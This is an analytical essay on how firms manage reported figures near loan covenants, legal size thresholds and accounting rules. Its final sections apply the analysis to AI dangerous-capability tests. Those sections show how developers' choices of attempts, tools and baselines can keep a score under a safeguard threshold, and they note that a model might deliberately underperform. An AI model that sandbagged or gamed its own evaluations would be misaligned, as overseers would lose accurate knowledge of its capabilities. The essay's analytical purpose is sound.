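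Lenders can also reduce the number of borrowers recorded past a threshold by moving it. *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments* (Luneva 2025) notes that borrowers and lenders often amend financial covenants, and attributes this partly to the relatively low cost of doing so. If a lender raises a ceiling from 4.0 to 4.25 shortly before the test, a borrower at 4.1 appears in the data as compliant with a little slack. To check for this, the draft compared each quarter's figures with the previous quarter's thresholds. It found some early adjustment, but not enough to account for most of the false breaches. The check did not address the pile-up itself, and negotiated changes may well explain part of it. They would still be metric management in a broad sense, but with the lender's consent.

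*Do Debt Covenants Constrain Leverage Prior to Violation?* provides further evidence that doesn't depend on bunching. It examines SFAS 160, an American accounting standard that incidentally loosened some covenants by changing how firms report their accounts. As in Pakistan's tax reform, behavior changed when the constraint changed. Firms that had been close to a breach took on more debt, and financially healthy firms accounted for the increase. These firms had apparently been borrowing less than they wanted in order to keep some room under their covenants.

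### Comparing firms on either side of the line

Bunching complicates research on what happens after a breach. Chava and Roberts used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares firms just past a threshold with firms just short of it. If chance alone decides which side a firm lands on, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and any difference in their later behavior is an effect of the breach. On this basis, they concluded that a breach cuts investment by about 1 percent of the capital stock per quarter, a 13 percent fall from its earlier level.

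If firms can choose which side of the threshold they land on, that reasoning fails. Firms just past it are those that could not avoid a breach or did not try to. They may have invested less even without one, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of a breach. Firms may also cut investment to avoid a breach. Vishay Intertechnology, an electronics manufacturer, told investors in its 2010 annual report that it had ways to keep within its covenants, "including deferral of capital expenditures and other discretionary spending". If many firms do this, investment is already low just on the safe side, and the comparison understates the effect.

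*Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* reran the investment test using true slack and found that investment was lower by 0.7 percent of the capital stock after a breach, a result that was only marginally significant. Dropping observations more than 100 percent away from the threshold removed only 137 observations, about 2 percent of the sample, but shrank the estimate to 0.2 percent. Within 50 percent of the threshold, the estimate was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The decline came from firms far from the threshold, where a regression-discontinuity design has no particular advantage in showing cause and effect.

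This doesn't show that breaches have no effect on investment. In a sample of about 6,000 observations, the 0.6 percent just past the line come to about three dozen, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Chava and Roberts had also reported nearly identical results for firms near the threshold, and had controlled for signs of manipulated earnings. In a 2020 response, which the draft cites, they pointed out that a break in the density is not proof of manipulation, and that if firms cut investment to avoid a breach, this too fits the idea that transfers of control matter. According to the draft, this is a different mechanism from the original paper's, in which creditors intervene after the breach.

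Studies avoid most false breaches when they take breaches from borrowers' disclosures, as Nini and colleagues did when they studied the dismissal of chief executives. Chava and Roberts used breaches calculated from the databases when they compared borrowers new to their lender with borrowers who had a long-standing lender, so that comparison is more exposed to false breaches.

### Do lenders forgive most breaches?

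False breaches have also affected a debate about how strictly lenders enforce covenants. In *Lender Forbearance*, Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2022) followed 5,171 loan packages from 1996 to 2008. Slack was negative in 31 percent of the quarterly observations, but borrowers disclosed a material violation in only 6.4 percent. They treated disclosure as the sign that a lender had acted, and estimated that lenders enforce about 11 percent of breaches.

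If that is right, crossing a covenant usually has little consequence for the borrower, who then has much less reason to avoid it. Several points support this argument. SEC rules require a borrower to disclose even a waived breach if it paid a fee or accepted new terms, so the consequences of an undisclosed breach were presumably minor. Enforcement also varied as one would expect if lenders were using discretion. The enforcement rate ranged from 5 to 18 percent over the period and peaked when credit was tight. It was about four percentage points lower where a loan had many lenders and the contract required more of them to agree. Bird and colleagues also found that lenders enforced the most severe breaches more often than slight ones, which practitioners call "foot-faults".

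They acknowledged that their measure of slack was noisy, so they put more weight on the existence of forbearance than on its exact rate. Their results held when they repeated the analysis on covenant types that contracts do not modify, on loans without scheduled threshold changes, and on loans that nobody renegotiated before maturity.

These checks probably don't go far enough. Two of the three deal with thresholds, but most false breaches come from the borrower's accounts. The third assumes that some covenants have standard definitions, and the contracts behind the false current-ratio breaches show that this assumption can be unreliable. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* first used the same method and reproduced an enforcement rate of roughly 10 percent. It then reclassified every apparent breach at a firm that said it was in compliance, and the rate rose to 94 percent.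 Using true slack also gave 94 percent. In some of the remaining cases, the text search for disclosures had failed. For example, it missed Fountain Powerboat Industries, which reported a coverage ratio of 0.37 against a required 1.75.

The draft also retested a finding from a companion paper by Bird and colleagues that lenders enforce covenants more often when under pressure to meet their own earnings targets. With the corrected data on breaches, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

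The 94 percent figure may also miss some breaches. If a lender forgave a breach or amended the covenant before the borrower filed its accounts, the borrower could truthfully state that it was in compliance, and the corrected data would count no breach. Stice (2018), in *The market response to implied debt covenant violations*, notes that managers often get waivers or new terms before the SEC requires them to disclose anything. The figure is the share of breaches visible in the filings that borrowers also acknowledged in words. It doesn't measure how many breaches lenders punished, since a borrower may disclose a breach that its lender went on to waive. The true rate of forbearance is unknown, but the estimate that lenders overlook nine breaches in ten looks much too high.

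Breaches also have consequences in the corrected data. Share prices fell by 3.9 percent over the three days around a filing that revealed a true breach, but did not react to false ones. Firms in true breach were about two and a half times as likely as the average firm in the sample to renegotiate their loan in the next quarter.

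## Evidence from regulatory size thresholds

A size threshold in law is the same for every firm, and a firm that outgrows it usually can't ask for a waiver the way a borrower in trouble can ask its lender to change a covenant. The threshold is also public, so researchers don't have to look it up contract by contract, but they still have to measure each firm's size. In France, two teams of economists counted employees differently and reached opposite views on whether firms really stay small.

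### The pile-up at 49 employees

For many years, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing scheme and an elected works council, a body of staff representatives that management must inform and consult. A works council can seldom veto a decision, so control doesn't pass to the staff as it passes to a bank after a firm breaches a loan covenant. But managers must explain large changes before making them.

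Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a sharp fall in the number of firms between 49 and 50 employees. Their data came from tax returns, and their main estimates use about 200,000 manufacturers in 2000. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to have the same number a year later (about 12 percent) than firms with 47 (4 percent) or 52 (2 percent).

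To estimate the cost of the threshold, they needed to know how firm sizes would be distributed without it. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with *n* employees is proportional to *n*^−β. They estimated β at about 1.8, so firms with 40 employees should be a little under 30 percent as common as firms with 20. The French data follow this pattern up to about 46 employees. Firms then cluster just below 50 and thin out until about 59. Beyond that, their numbers fall at the same rate as before, but from a lower level. The estimates imply that, if the tax records contained no errors, about 13 times as many firms would have exactly 49 employees as the power law alone predicts.

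Most of the estimated cost comes from that lower level. Let *T* be the number of firms above the gap as a share of the number that the power law would predict from smaller firms. In the model, the regulation then works like a tax that multiplies the cost of labor by

τ = *T*^(−(1−θ)/(β−1)),

where θ describes how quickly the returns to adding workers diminish (a value of 1 would mean not at all). With θ at 0.8, a shortfall of about 9 percent gives their estimate of τ, 1.023, which is equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

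From this they calculated a national cost of 3.4 percent of GDP, mainly because French wages adjust too little to absorb the tax, so unemployment rises. With fully flexible wages the figure is 1.3 percent, nearly all of it the cost of complying, which they count as waste. The jump in cost at the threshold is much smaller. The estimate includes a fixed part of −0.94 of one worker's annual wage, so the total at 50 employees is 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's wage, roughly €6,700 a year. The national figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that firm sizes would otherwise follow a single power law across the whole range.

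Another model of the same pile-up produced a much lower estimate of the rules' cost. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, assumed that a firm pays most of the cost once, when it first reaches 50 employees. They estimated a one-off cost of about a year's salary for an average employee, and a payroll tax of 0.04 percent. In their model, removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent if the number of firms stayed the same. Garicano and colleagues object that firms that had passed 50 employees in the previous five years still tended to stay at 49, though they should already have paid any one-off cost.

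### False reports or real restraint

Both estimates assume that a firm reporting 49 employees has about 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) tested this assumption in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Employers report the headcount in the tax data themselves, in an annex to their return. They also send the social-security system a record of every paid job, with start and end dates. The researchers used these records to recalculate the headcount under the same definition, the average number of employees at the end of each quarter. The pile-up disappeared, leaving a smooth distribution through 50.

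The two counts often differed even where firms had no reason to lie. Only 10 to 20 percent of firms declared exactly the rebuilt figure, whatever their size. But the share declaring too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold, and careless counting would not explain that increase.

Noise in the rebuilt figures might still have hidden a real pile-up, as errors in the loan databases did. If firms really bunched at 49 employees, random errors would move some of them to 50 in the rebuilt data, making them seem to under-report by one, and about as many to 48, making them seem to over-report by one. Askenazy and colleagues found spikes only in under-reporting. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped at a rebuilt size of 50, under-reporting by two jumped at 51, and so on. The jumps were still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

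Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but thought it minor, because employers who lie to the authorities risk fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Askenazy and colleagues reply that this headcount generally has no effect on a firm's taxes, so a wrong figure carries no fine. Labor inspectors look for workers whom the employer has not declared at all. The national statistical office trusted the figure so little that from 2008 it replaced it with other data where it could.

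Garicano and colleagues also saw signs of real adjustment. Just below the threshold, annual hours per worker were 1,710 rather than the expected 1,650, and investment per worker was also higher. Underreporting headcount could produce both patterns, however. If total hours come from payroll records, a firm with 51 workers that declares 49 will appear to get 4 percent more hours from each, which is close to the reported difference of 3.6 percent.

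Their remaining argument is stronger. They also found a drop at 50 in the social-security data, though a smaller one. They studied manufacturers in 2000, whereas Askenazy and colleagues studied the private sector from 2002 to 2015, so some manufacturers may really have kept their headcount below 50. But the cluster of declared headcounts just below 50 is poor evidence of how many did.

Under-reporting was useful because staff and unions could not see the figure that mattered in law. For works councils, the law counted full-time equivalents, and a firm had to exceed the limit for 12 months out of three years. Employers did not have to declare that number, but the headcount from their tax return was often available free online. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trade union that searches for firms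 that ought to have a works council and can find only those with a declared headcount of 50 or more. Inside the firm, only an accountant appointed by the works council could see all the necessary records, so staff without a council could not prove that they were entitled to one.

Firms behaved as if the legal threshold applied to their public headcount figure rather than to full-time equivalents. The share with a works council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared headcount passed 49. It did not jump when the full-time equivalent passed 50, and more than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed no election report. Going to court was slow. In one dispute over profit-sharing for 2005, the employer's auditor put the workforce in November 2004 at 49.98 and the works council's auditor put it at 50.31. France's highest civil court accepted the works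 council's figure only in 2017.

Firms that declared 50 or more employees earned about €1,100 less per employee than those just below the threshold, or €55,000 less for a firm with 50 employees. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing, but one of their inputs looks ten times too high. They put the works council's budget, 0.2 percent of payroll, at €29,000. A firm with 50 employees has a payroll of only about €1.5 million, so the budget should be about €3,000. With that correction, the two obligations explain closer to €30,000.

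They also suggest that some managers dislike losing exclusive control of the firm. Like chief executives with covenants, these managers have personal reasons to keep the reported number on the right side of the threshold. Most firms seem only to have delayed declaring 50 employees. Those declaring 49 kept growing about as fast as others, and ten years after under-reporting, firms were almost as likely as their peers to declare 50 or more.

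### Seats on German boards

German law gives employees votes as well as a right to be consulted. In a company with more than 500 employees, they generally elect a third of the supervisory board, which in a stock corporation appoints and dismisses the top managers. Above 2,000 employees, they elect half, but the shareholders can choose the chair, who has a casting vote. These two thresholds are the closest in this section to the transfer of control in a loan.

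A German firm can avoid the requirements for worker representation on its board by changing its legal form, without limiting or misstating its headcount. When a company becomes a European Company, a corporate form under EU law, it negotiates worker representation with its staff. If they don't agree, the default is broadly to keep the previous arrangement. A firm that converts at 450 employees, with no workers on its board, can therefore grow to 5,000 without adding any. Corporate groups can also avoid the lower threshold of 500 employees, because the law counts a subsidiary's employees toward the parent's total only if the two have certain formal ties, such as a contract giving the parent command of the subsidiary. A histogram of German headcounts would not show either kind of avoidance. Researchers could better test for avoidance by looking for firms that change their legal form shortly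 before they reach a threshold.

Avoiding worker directors may not make a company more profitable. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a 1994 reform that dropped the one-third rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones. It found that worker directors increased investment and had no clear effect on profitability. If the same is true of larger firms, those that avoid the rule may be doing so more to protect owners' and managers' control than to protect profits.

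### Bank asset lines in the United States

Bank assets are harder to misstate than a French firm's headcount, because banks report them to supervisors every quarter. The US Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion of assets. Above $10 billion, a bank had to run annual stress tests (estimates of its losses in a severe recession), accept a cap on debit-card fees and answer to a new supervisor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Above $50 billion, it also faced tighter capital and liquidity rules and had to plan each year for how it could be wound down in an orderly way if it failed.

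Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, counted the banks within $1 billion of the lower line. The ratio of banks just above the line to banks just below it fell from 1.09 before the Act to 0.42 afterwards. They found no similar change at round numbers with no regulatory meaning, such as $20 billion and $40 billion.

They then estimated the cost of crossing from the size of the largest bank that would shrink to avoid it. If that bank would otherwise hold assets *A*, the threshold is *L* and Δ = ln(*A*/*L*), the cost as a share of annual profits is

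τ = 1 − (1 + Δ)e^(−Δ).

For the $10 billion threshold, *A* is about $11 billion and the estimated cost is 0.41 percent of profits. So a bank could give up about a tenth of its assets and lose less than half a percent of its profits, because a bank near its most profitable size earns little on its last few loans.

Crossing $50 billion added another 0.11 percent. For a bank of that size, the two sets of rules together cost about $4.2 million a year. Industry surveys produced much higher estimates, from 1.8 to 9.9 percent of profits, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate to win relief. The researchers' own estimate would be too low, though, if some banks wanted to shrink but could not in time.

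Banks' behavior after the rules changed supports the view that they had been responding to regulation. Congress relaxed the Act in 2018, and from 2020 regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that bunching below $50 billion then faded and that banks grew past that level about twice as often as before. A new cluster formed at around $90 billion, below the $100 billion threshold. Clustering below $250 billion was weaker, which is consistent with the rules there mostly tightening existing requirements. Five banks still passed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, but these numbers are too small to show whether the new rules slowed growth.

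Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2022), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks also slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in deposits less quickly, and sped it up as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks. This makes sense at a notch, because a bank pays the cost of crossing even if it stops at $10.1 billion, so it gains little by stopping there.

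A fixed threshold also covers more banks as prices rise and the economy grows. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that bank associations have asked the Federal Reserve to raise its thresholds to account for growth and inflation since 2019, and to index them from now on. A paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues that several thresholds have encouraged mergers and shifted costs to consumers. Indexing would stop inflation from pushing banks over a threshold, but banks would still have a reason to stay just below it.

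### Public float and audits

Some American thresholds add work for a firm without giving anyone new authority over it. One depends on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. A listed company with a public float of $75 million or more has generally needed an outside auditor's report on its internal financial controls, a requirement that began with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

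Firms responded to this threshold too. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that firms with a reason to stay below it invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and published more bad news, all of which can hold down the float. Ewens, Xiao and Xu, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching at several float thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. They used the size of the bunching to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed firm 4.1 percent of its market value. This estimate covers the rules as a whole, so it isn't comparable with the cost of crossing a single threshold.

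Small banks behave similarly near $500 million in assets, where an audit becomes compulsory. *Bank Audit, Regulatory Costs and Strategic Growth* (Vijayaraghavan and Wu, 2021) found that banks near this threshold slow their growth, but less so if they pay more to borrow. A plausible reason is that an audit reassures lenders, which offsets some of its cost for these banks.

### Why some pile-ups are larger than others

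The table separates the thresholds that shift some control from those that only add costs, and gives an easy way to stay below each.

| Threshold | Who gains a say over the firm | An easy way to stay below |
|---|---|---|
| France, 50 employees | Staff, who must be consulted | Declare a lower headcount |
| Germany, 500 and 2,000 employees | Staff, who elect board members | Change legal form before growing |
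| US banks, $10 billion | A second supervisor | Take fewer deposits |
| US banks, $50 billion (until the 2018 law) | The Federal Reserve, which could object to a bank's capital plan and so block dividends | Take fewer deposits or sell assets |
| US banks, $500 million | Nobody; the bank needs an audit | Grow more slowly |
| US listed firms, $75 million float | Nobody; the firm needs an auditor's report on its controls | Pay out cash or buy back shares |

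Firms also bunch below thresholds that require only an audit or a report, so a threshold doesn't have to shift control to cause bunching. The thresholds here that do shift control also bring new expenses, so they can't show whether firms avoid a loss of control more strongly than a cost of the same size. The French and German studies give some reason to think that managers mind losing control for its own sake, but they don't measure how much.

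The cost of crossing a threshold clearly affects whether firms stay below it. The cluster of banks just under $50 billion faded after regulators removed most of the requirements at that size, and the new threshold that added more requirements had the larger cluster. The ease of staying below matters at least as much. A bank gives up little profit by shrinking slightly, and a French employer could declare 49 workers at almost no cost. German companies could avoid the rule without changing their headcount, so a small cluster below the German threshold would not show that they accepted it.

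Pile-ups are often small elsewhere. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of India, Italy, Portugal and Sri Lanka in which firms grew more slowly just below a size threshold, but the overall distribution of firm sizes barely changed. They suggest that this is because these countries have many overlapping regulations, enforce them unevenly or measure employment badly. Where a country has many thresholds, crossing any single one adds little to a firm's total burden, and weak enforcement makes it less burdensome to cross one openly. Poor measurement may only hide firms' response from the data.

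Better measurement revealed bunching in the loan data. In France, however, the bunching disappeared with better measurement, because employers had created it only in the headcounts they reported. AI developers' self-reported compute figures could mislead in the same way.

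## Managing the reported number

French employers who declared 49 workers while employing 51 were practicing reporting management, which means changing the measurement but not the underlying facts. A real action, such as cutting the research budget, changes the firm itself. An AI developer that tested a model half-heartedly and reported a low score would be managing the report, because the model's abilities would stay the same.

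The French declarations were false, but much of the reporting management in company accounts involves no false statement, because many accounting figures are estimates. Suppose customers owe a company $50 million, and in most years between 4 and 6 percent of such debts go unpaid. The managers must deduct an allowance for the expected losses now. The allowance is $3 million at 6 percent and $2 million at 4 percent, so the lower estimate adds $1 million to pre-tax profit and, ignoring tax, to net worth. Managers who use 4 percent because they expect it are exercising honest judgment, but those who expect 5 percent and use 4 because a covenant test is due are managing the number. If they also know that a customer owing $5 million has gone bankrupt, and leave that debt at full value, they have broken the accounting rules.

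According to the encyclopedia entry *Earnings Management*, the accounting researchers Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner say that earnings management and fraud both involve an intent to distort, but only fraud breaks accounting standards. Earnings management therefore differs from honest judgment only in the manager's intent, which nobody else can observe. Becker (2003) summarizes their example of a software company that sets aside part of each sale as payment for future customer support, which makes profit smoother than cash flow. These entries could be sound accounting, but they would be earnings management if managers made them to reach a forecast.

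### Accruals

A firm's total accruals are its net income minus its cash flow from operations. Managers have little freedom over some accruals, such as what the firm owes its suppliers, but much more over those that require forecasts, such as bad debts, unsold stock and the useful life of machines. Auditors limit this freedom but do not remove it. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2003) collected 515 attempts at earnings management from a survey of 253 auditors at one large firm. About half of the attempts would have raised income, and the auditors required a correction in 52 percent of those.

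Accruals also reverse. If 5 percent of customers fail to pay after the firm allowed for 4, the firm must record the missing $0.5 million as an expense later. A manager who uses an accrual to pass this quarter's test therefore lowers a later quarter's earnings, which makes sense only if results will have improved by then or a later breach would do less harm.

The lender may know all this and still be unable to act, because a covenant usually depends on the reported figure. If a generous estimate is within the rules, a million dollars of net worth from it counts as much as a million in cash. An investor who suspects that a company has inflated its profit, by contrast, can pay less for the shares. Where a contract depends on the reported number, metric management can therefore work even if the other side can easily see it, which the earlier argument assumed was impossible.

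### Estimating the discretionary part

Since researchers cannot observe intent, they estimate the accruals that a firm's business would normally produce and call the remainder discretionary. Most use a version of a model that the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones published in 1991. For firms in the same industry and period, they fit

*TA*/*A* = α(1/*A*) + β(Δ*REV*/*A*) + γ(*PPE*/*A*) + ε.

Here *TA* is total accruals, *A* is total assets at the start of the period, Δ*REV* is the change in revenue, *PPE* is property, plant and equipment, and ε is the unexplained part. Growing sales usually bring more unpaid customer invoices and inventory, which raise accruals. Depreciation of buildings and machines lowers them.

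Jones's model treats all revenue as genuine. A firm that books doubtful credit sales therefore raises its own "normal" accruals and hides part of the manipulation. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney suggested a modification in 1995, which subtracts the growth in receivables (Δ*REC*) from the growth in revenue when computing the normal level. Discretionary accruals are then

*DA* = *TA*/*A* − [α(1/*A*) + β(Δ*REV* − Δ*REC*)/*A* + γ(*PPE*/*A*)],

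with the values of α, β and γ estimated from comparable firms.

Take a borrower that must keep $100 million of net worth and started the year with $200 million of assets. Its revenue rises by $20 million and its receivables by $8 million, and it has $100 million of property, plant and equipment. Net income is $6 million and operating cash flow is $8 million, so total accruals are −$2 million, or −1.0 percent of assets. Suppose comparable firms give α = 0.4 (in millions of dollars), β = 0.10 and γ = −0.06. Normal accruals are then

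0.4/200 + 0.10 × 12/200 − 0.06 × 100/200 = −0.022,

or −$4.4 million. The discretionary part is the difference, $2.4 million. If the firm reported net worth of $101 million, it would have been at $98.6 million without those accruals, again ignoring tax, and in breach. The unmodified model would put the discretionary part at only $1.6 million.

This result is very imprecise because the remainder includes everything unusual about the firm, not just its managers' choices. If ordinary firms differ from the model's prediction by 5 percent of assets, or $10 million here, an estimate of $2.4 million is too small to show that any single firm managed its earnings. An average of $2.4 million across about 70 such firms would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Accrual studies can therefore show that a group of firms probably managed its earnings, but seldom which firms did.

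The model can also be wrong in the same direction for a whole group. It is unreliable for fast-growing firms and least reliable for firms in financial distress, which are often the ones near a covenant threshold. A failing manufacturer may sell off its stock without replacing it, which lowers its accruals regardless of its accounting choices. Dechow and colleagues, who studied the shortage of small losses, found a correlation above 80 percent between discretionary and total accruals, so the model apparently removes little from the total.

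### Accruals around a covenant breach

The early covenant studies examined the past accounts of firms that had reported a breach. Sweeney (1994) found that firms approaching default had made accounting changes that raised income. DeFond and Jiambalvo (1994) examined accruals at 94 firms and found signs of upward manipulation in the year before the breach. Their evidence for the year of the breach was less consistent.

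Some of the inconsistency may come from studying one method at a time. In *The Effect of Technical Default Cost on Discretionary Accounting Decisions*, HassabElnaby, Mosebach and colleagues (2014) analyzed changes of accounting method and discretionary accruals together at 221 firms that first breached a covenant between 1994 and 2000. Firms that used more of one used less of the other. A study of accruals alone would therefore miss a manager who had already improved the reported number enough by changing how the firm values its inventory. Both methods were also more common where a breach was expected to be expensive, as the simple cost model predicts. But HassabElnaby and colleagues inferred the expected cost from what lenders did after the breach, which assumes managers could predict it.

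Annual accounts are too coarse to study quarterly covenant tests well. In *Accrual Manipulation and Real Earnings Management Activities around Debt Covenant Violation*, Butt, Chamberlain and Sarkar used quarterly data and counted only breaches that followed at least eight quarters without one. They found abnormally high accruals in the quarter of the breach and in the quarters immediately before and after it. Jha (2013), in *Earnings management around debt-covenant violations*, also found that firms managed earnings upward in the quarters before a breach, but found that they managed them downward once in breach.

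The two studies agree about what firms do as they approach the threshold, which matters most for the debt covenant hypothesis. Their disagreement about what firms do after crossing it is less surprising, because a borrower in breach has mixed incentives. Good results may strengthen its bargaining position with the bank, while bad ones may persuade the bank that the borrower needs easier terms. Jaggi and Lee (2002) found that distressed firms that obtained waivers had used accruals to raise income, while those that had to restructure their debt had used them to lower it.

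Studies that start from reported breaches miss the managers who succeeded in avoiding one, as Butt and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of 1,000 borrowers, the 80 that moved up to the threshold would not be in such a sample. If even the firms that breached show raised accruals, those that avoided a breach this way may well have raised theirs more.

Comparing firms by their distance from the threshold avoids this problem. *Impact of proximity to debt covenant violation on earnings management* found that firms close to a breach or already in technical default managed earnings more than firms far from one, through both accruals and real actions. But this comparison requires an accurate measure of distance, and measures based on the standard loan databases are often wrong.

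### Studies that found little or nothing

Healy and Palepu (1989), in *The Effectiveness of Accounting-Based Dividend Covenants*, followed 126 firms that came close to the limit in a covenant restricting their dividends. In earlier years, the earnings the covenant left free could have sustained these firms' dividends for seven to nine years on average, but this suddenly fell to 1.2 years. The firms cut their dividends, and cut them more where the limit was tighter. They did not switch accounting methods, apart from changes to pension assumptions that seem to have been meant to save cash. This is a fairly mild test of the hypothesis, since a firm can comply with a dividend covenant by paying out less.

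The result in *Accounting choice in troubled companies* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, 1994) is harder to dismiss. The paper compares 29 troubled firms that cut dividends because of a binding covenant with 47 that cut them without one. If covenants drive accounting choices, the first group should have had higher accruals in the years before the cut. Only one of the ten years of data showed a difference in that direction, and it was marginal. In the year of the cut, both groups had very large negative accruals, averaging 19.9 percent of the equity they had held before their losses began. Much of this came from shrinking inventories, which more plausibly reflect real trouble than accounting choices. Many of the firms also took write-offs, and 87 percent were renegotiating with lenders, unions, the government or their own managers, who might have conceded more to a firm that looked weak.

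DeAngelo and colleagues note that they selected firms with repeated losses, and a firm with low accruals is more likely to report a loss. That would explain why accruals were low in both groups, but not why the groups were so similar. Their finding suggests that serious distress can outweigh the incentive to stay within a covenant. It is weaker evidence about a healthy firm that is about to miss a covenant by a million dollars.

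Many managers near a breach seem not to manage earnings. Computerwoche reports on a study by Beneish, Press and Vargus of 462 firms that went into technical default between 1983 and 1997. At 57 percent of them, managers had neither inflated earnings nor traded on inside knowledge beforehand.

On balance, accrual studies support the debt covenant hypothesis less firmly than the pile-up in borrowers' own filings does. They mainly show one way firms could have produced that pile-up. Cases where firms have an incentive to report lower earnings are stronger evidence, because general optimism cannot explain them. Gopalan, Martin and Srinivasan (2016), in *Accounting based regulation and earnings management*, studied India, where only firms with negative net worth could apply for bankruptcy protection. Firms managed their earnings downward to qualify. When the law strengthened creditors' rights,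 firms outside the large business groups did this less.

### Whether shareholders lose by it

Managing earnings to avoid a covenant breach can benefit shareholders. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance*, Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva (2022) matched firms that breached a covenant with firms that had a similar risk of a breach but avoided it. On average, shareholders did better when a firm avoided a breach by managing accruals than when it breached without managing its earnings. Real actions that failed to prevent a breach left shareholders worse off. Dyreng and colleagues conclude that lenders use the powers a breach gives them to protect repayment, partly at shareholders' expense.

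This can be true even though Nini and colleagues found above-benchmark returns after breaches, because a firm can recover under its lender's supervision and still do worse than a similar firm that never breached. The matching may also be imperfect, since a firm with enough room in its accounts to avoid a breach was perhaps healthier to begin with.

### Choices that move an AI test score

A developer has at least as much room to adjust the score on a dangerous-capability test as a manager has to adjust earnings through accruals. The score estimates what a model could do in other people's hands, and the developer has to make many choices to produce it. None of the choices below changes the model the developer will release.

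| Choice | Makes a crossing look less likely | Makes a crossing look more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | A plain prompt, on a version trained to refuse | Weeks of prompting and fine-tuning, on a version that does not refuse |
| Attempts | One try per task | Many tries, counting the best |
| Tools | Text only | Web search, code and specialist software |
| Task selection | Very hard tasks, or ones that often break | Tasks the model's users would really face |
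| Human baseline | Comparison with experts | Comparison with novices |
| Checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) | An early one | The final one, or the best of several |
| Inconclusive result | "Not shown to have crossed" | "Not shown to be below" |

As with bad debts, each choice can be honest. A team may test an early checkpoint because the tests take weeks, or turn off web access because it wants to measure what the model can answer from its training alone. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which would lower the score without the developer choosing to.

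A firm has to correct an accrual such as an optimistic allowance for bad debts when its customers fail to pay, but a test score that understates a model's ability stays uncorrected until somebody other than the developer, such as an outside evaluator or a criminal, gets the model to perform better.

### How the number of attempts can decide the result

Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model solves 35 percent of a set of 100 hacking tasks. On 20 of the tasks the model succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, on 30 it succeeds in 20 percent, and on the other 50 it never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and one success is enough, the expected score after *k* attempts, in percent, is

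*S*(*k*) = 20(1 − 0.2^*k*) + 30(1 − 0.8^*k*).

The model scores 22 percent with one attempt, far below the threshold. It scores 34.5 percent with three attempts and 37.7 percent with four, so allowing a fourth attempt puts the same model above the threshold. Further attempts add less and less, reaching 46.8 percent with ten, because no number of attempts helps with the last 50 tasks.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and try again with little effort, so a test that allows one attempt understates the danger. Someone following a biological protocol might lose weeks and expensive materials with each failure, so a low number is more realistic in that case. A developer that wants to stay below 35 percent can make a reasonable argument for three attempts.

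Sampling error gives the developer more freedom. If the 100 tasks stand for a larger class of similar tasks, a score of 34.5 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 25 to 44 percent, which is too wide to show which side of the threshold the model is on. Whether the safeguards apply then depends on who has the burden of proof. This result triggers them if the developer must prove that the model is below the threshold, but not if someone else must prove that it is above.

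### How far such choices have moved real results

Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 gave several scores for the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The basic score was 62.3 percent. Leaving out 11 tasks that didn't run properly on Anthropic's systems raised it to 63.7 percent. On the remaining 489 tasks, the score rose to 70.3 percent when the model made many attempts in parallel and another model helped choose among them. Anthropic disclosed all this in its notes.

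The effect can be larger in tests closer to a dangerous capability. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising each model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens because of the cost therefore reports a lower ability than an attacker who runs the model for longer would find.

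Human baselines matter just as much in tests of how much a model helps people. In a trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had judged that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would be a significant increase. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 percent, the ratio would have been nearly 2.9. The margin of error on that group's score was 13 points, which alone would allow a ratio from 1.7 to 5.3.

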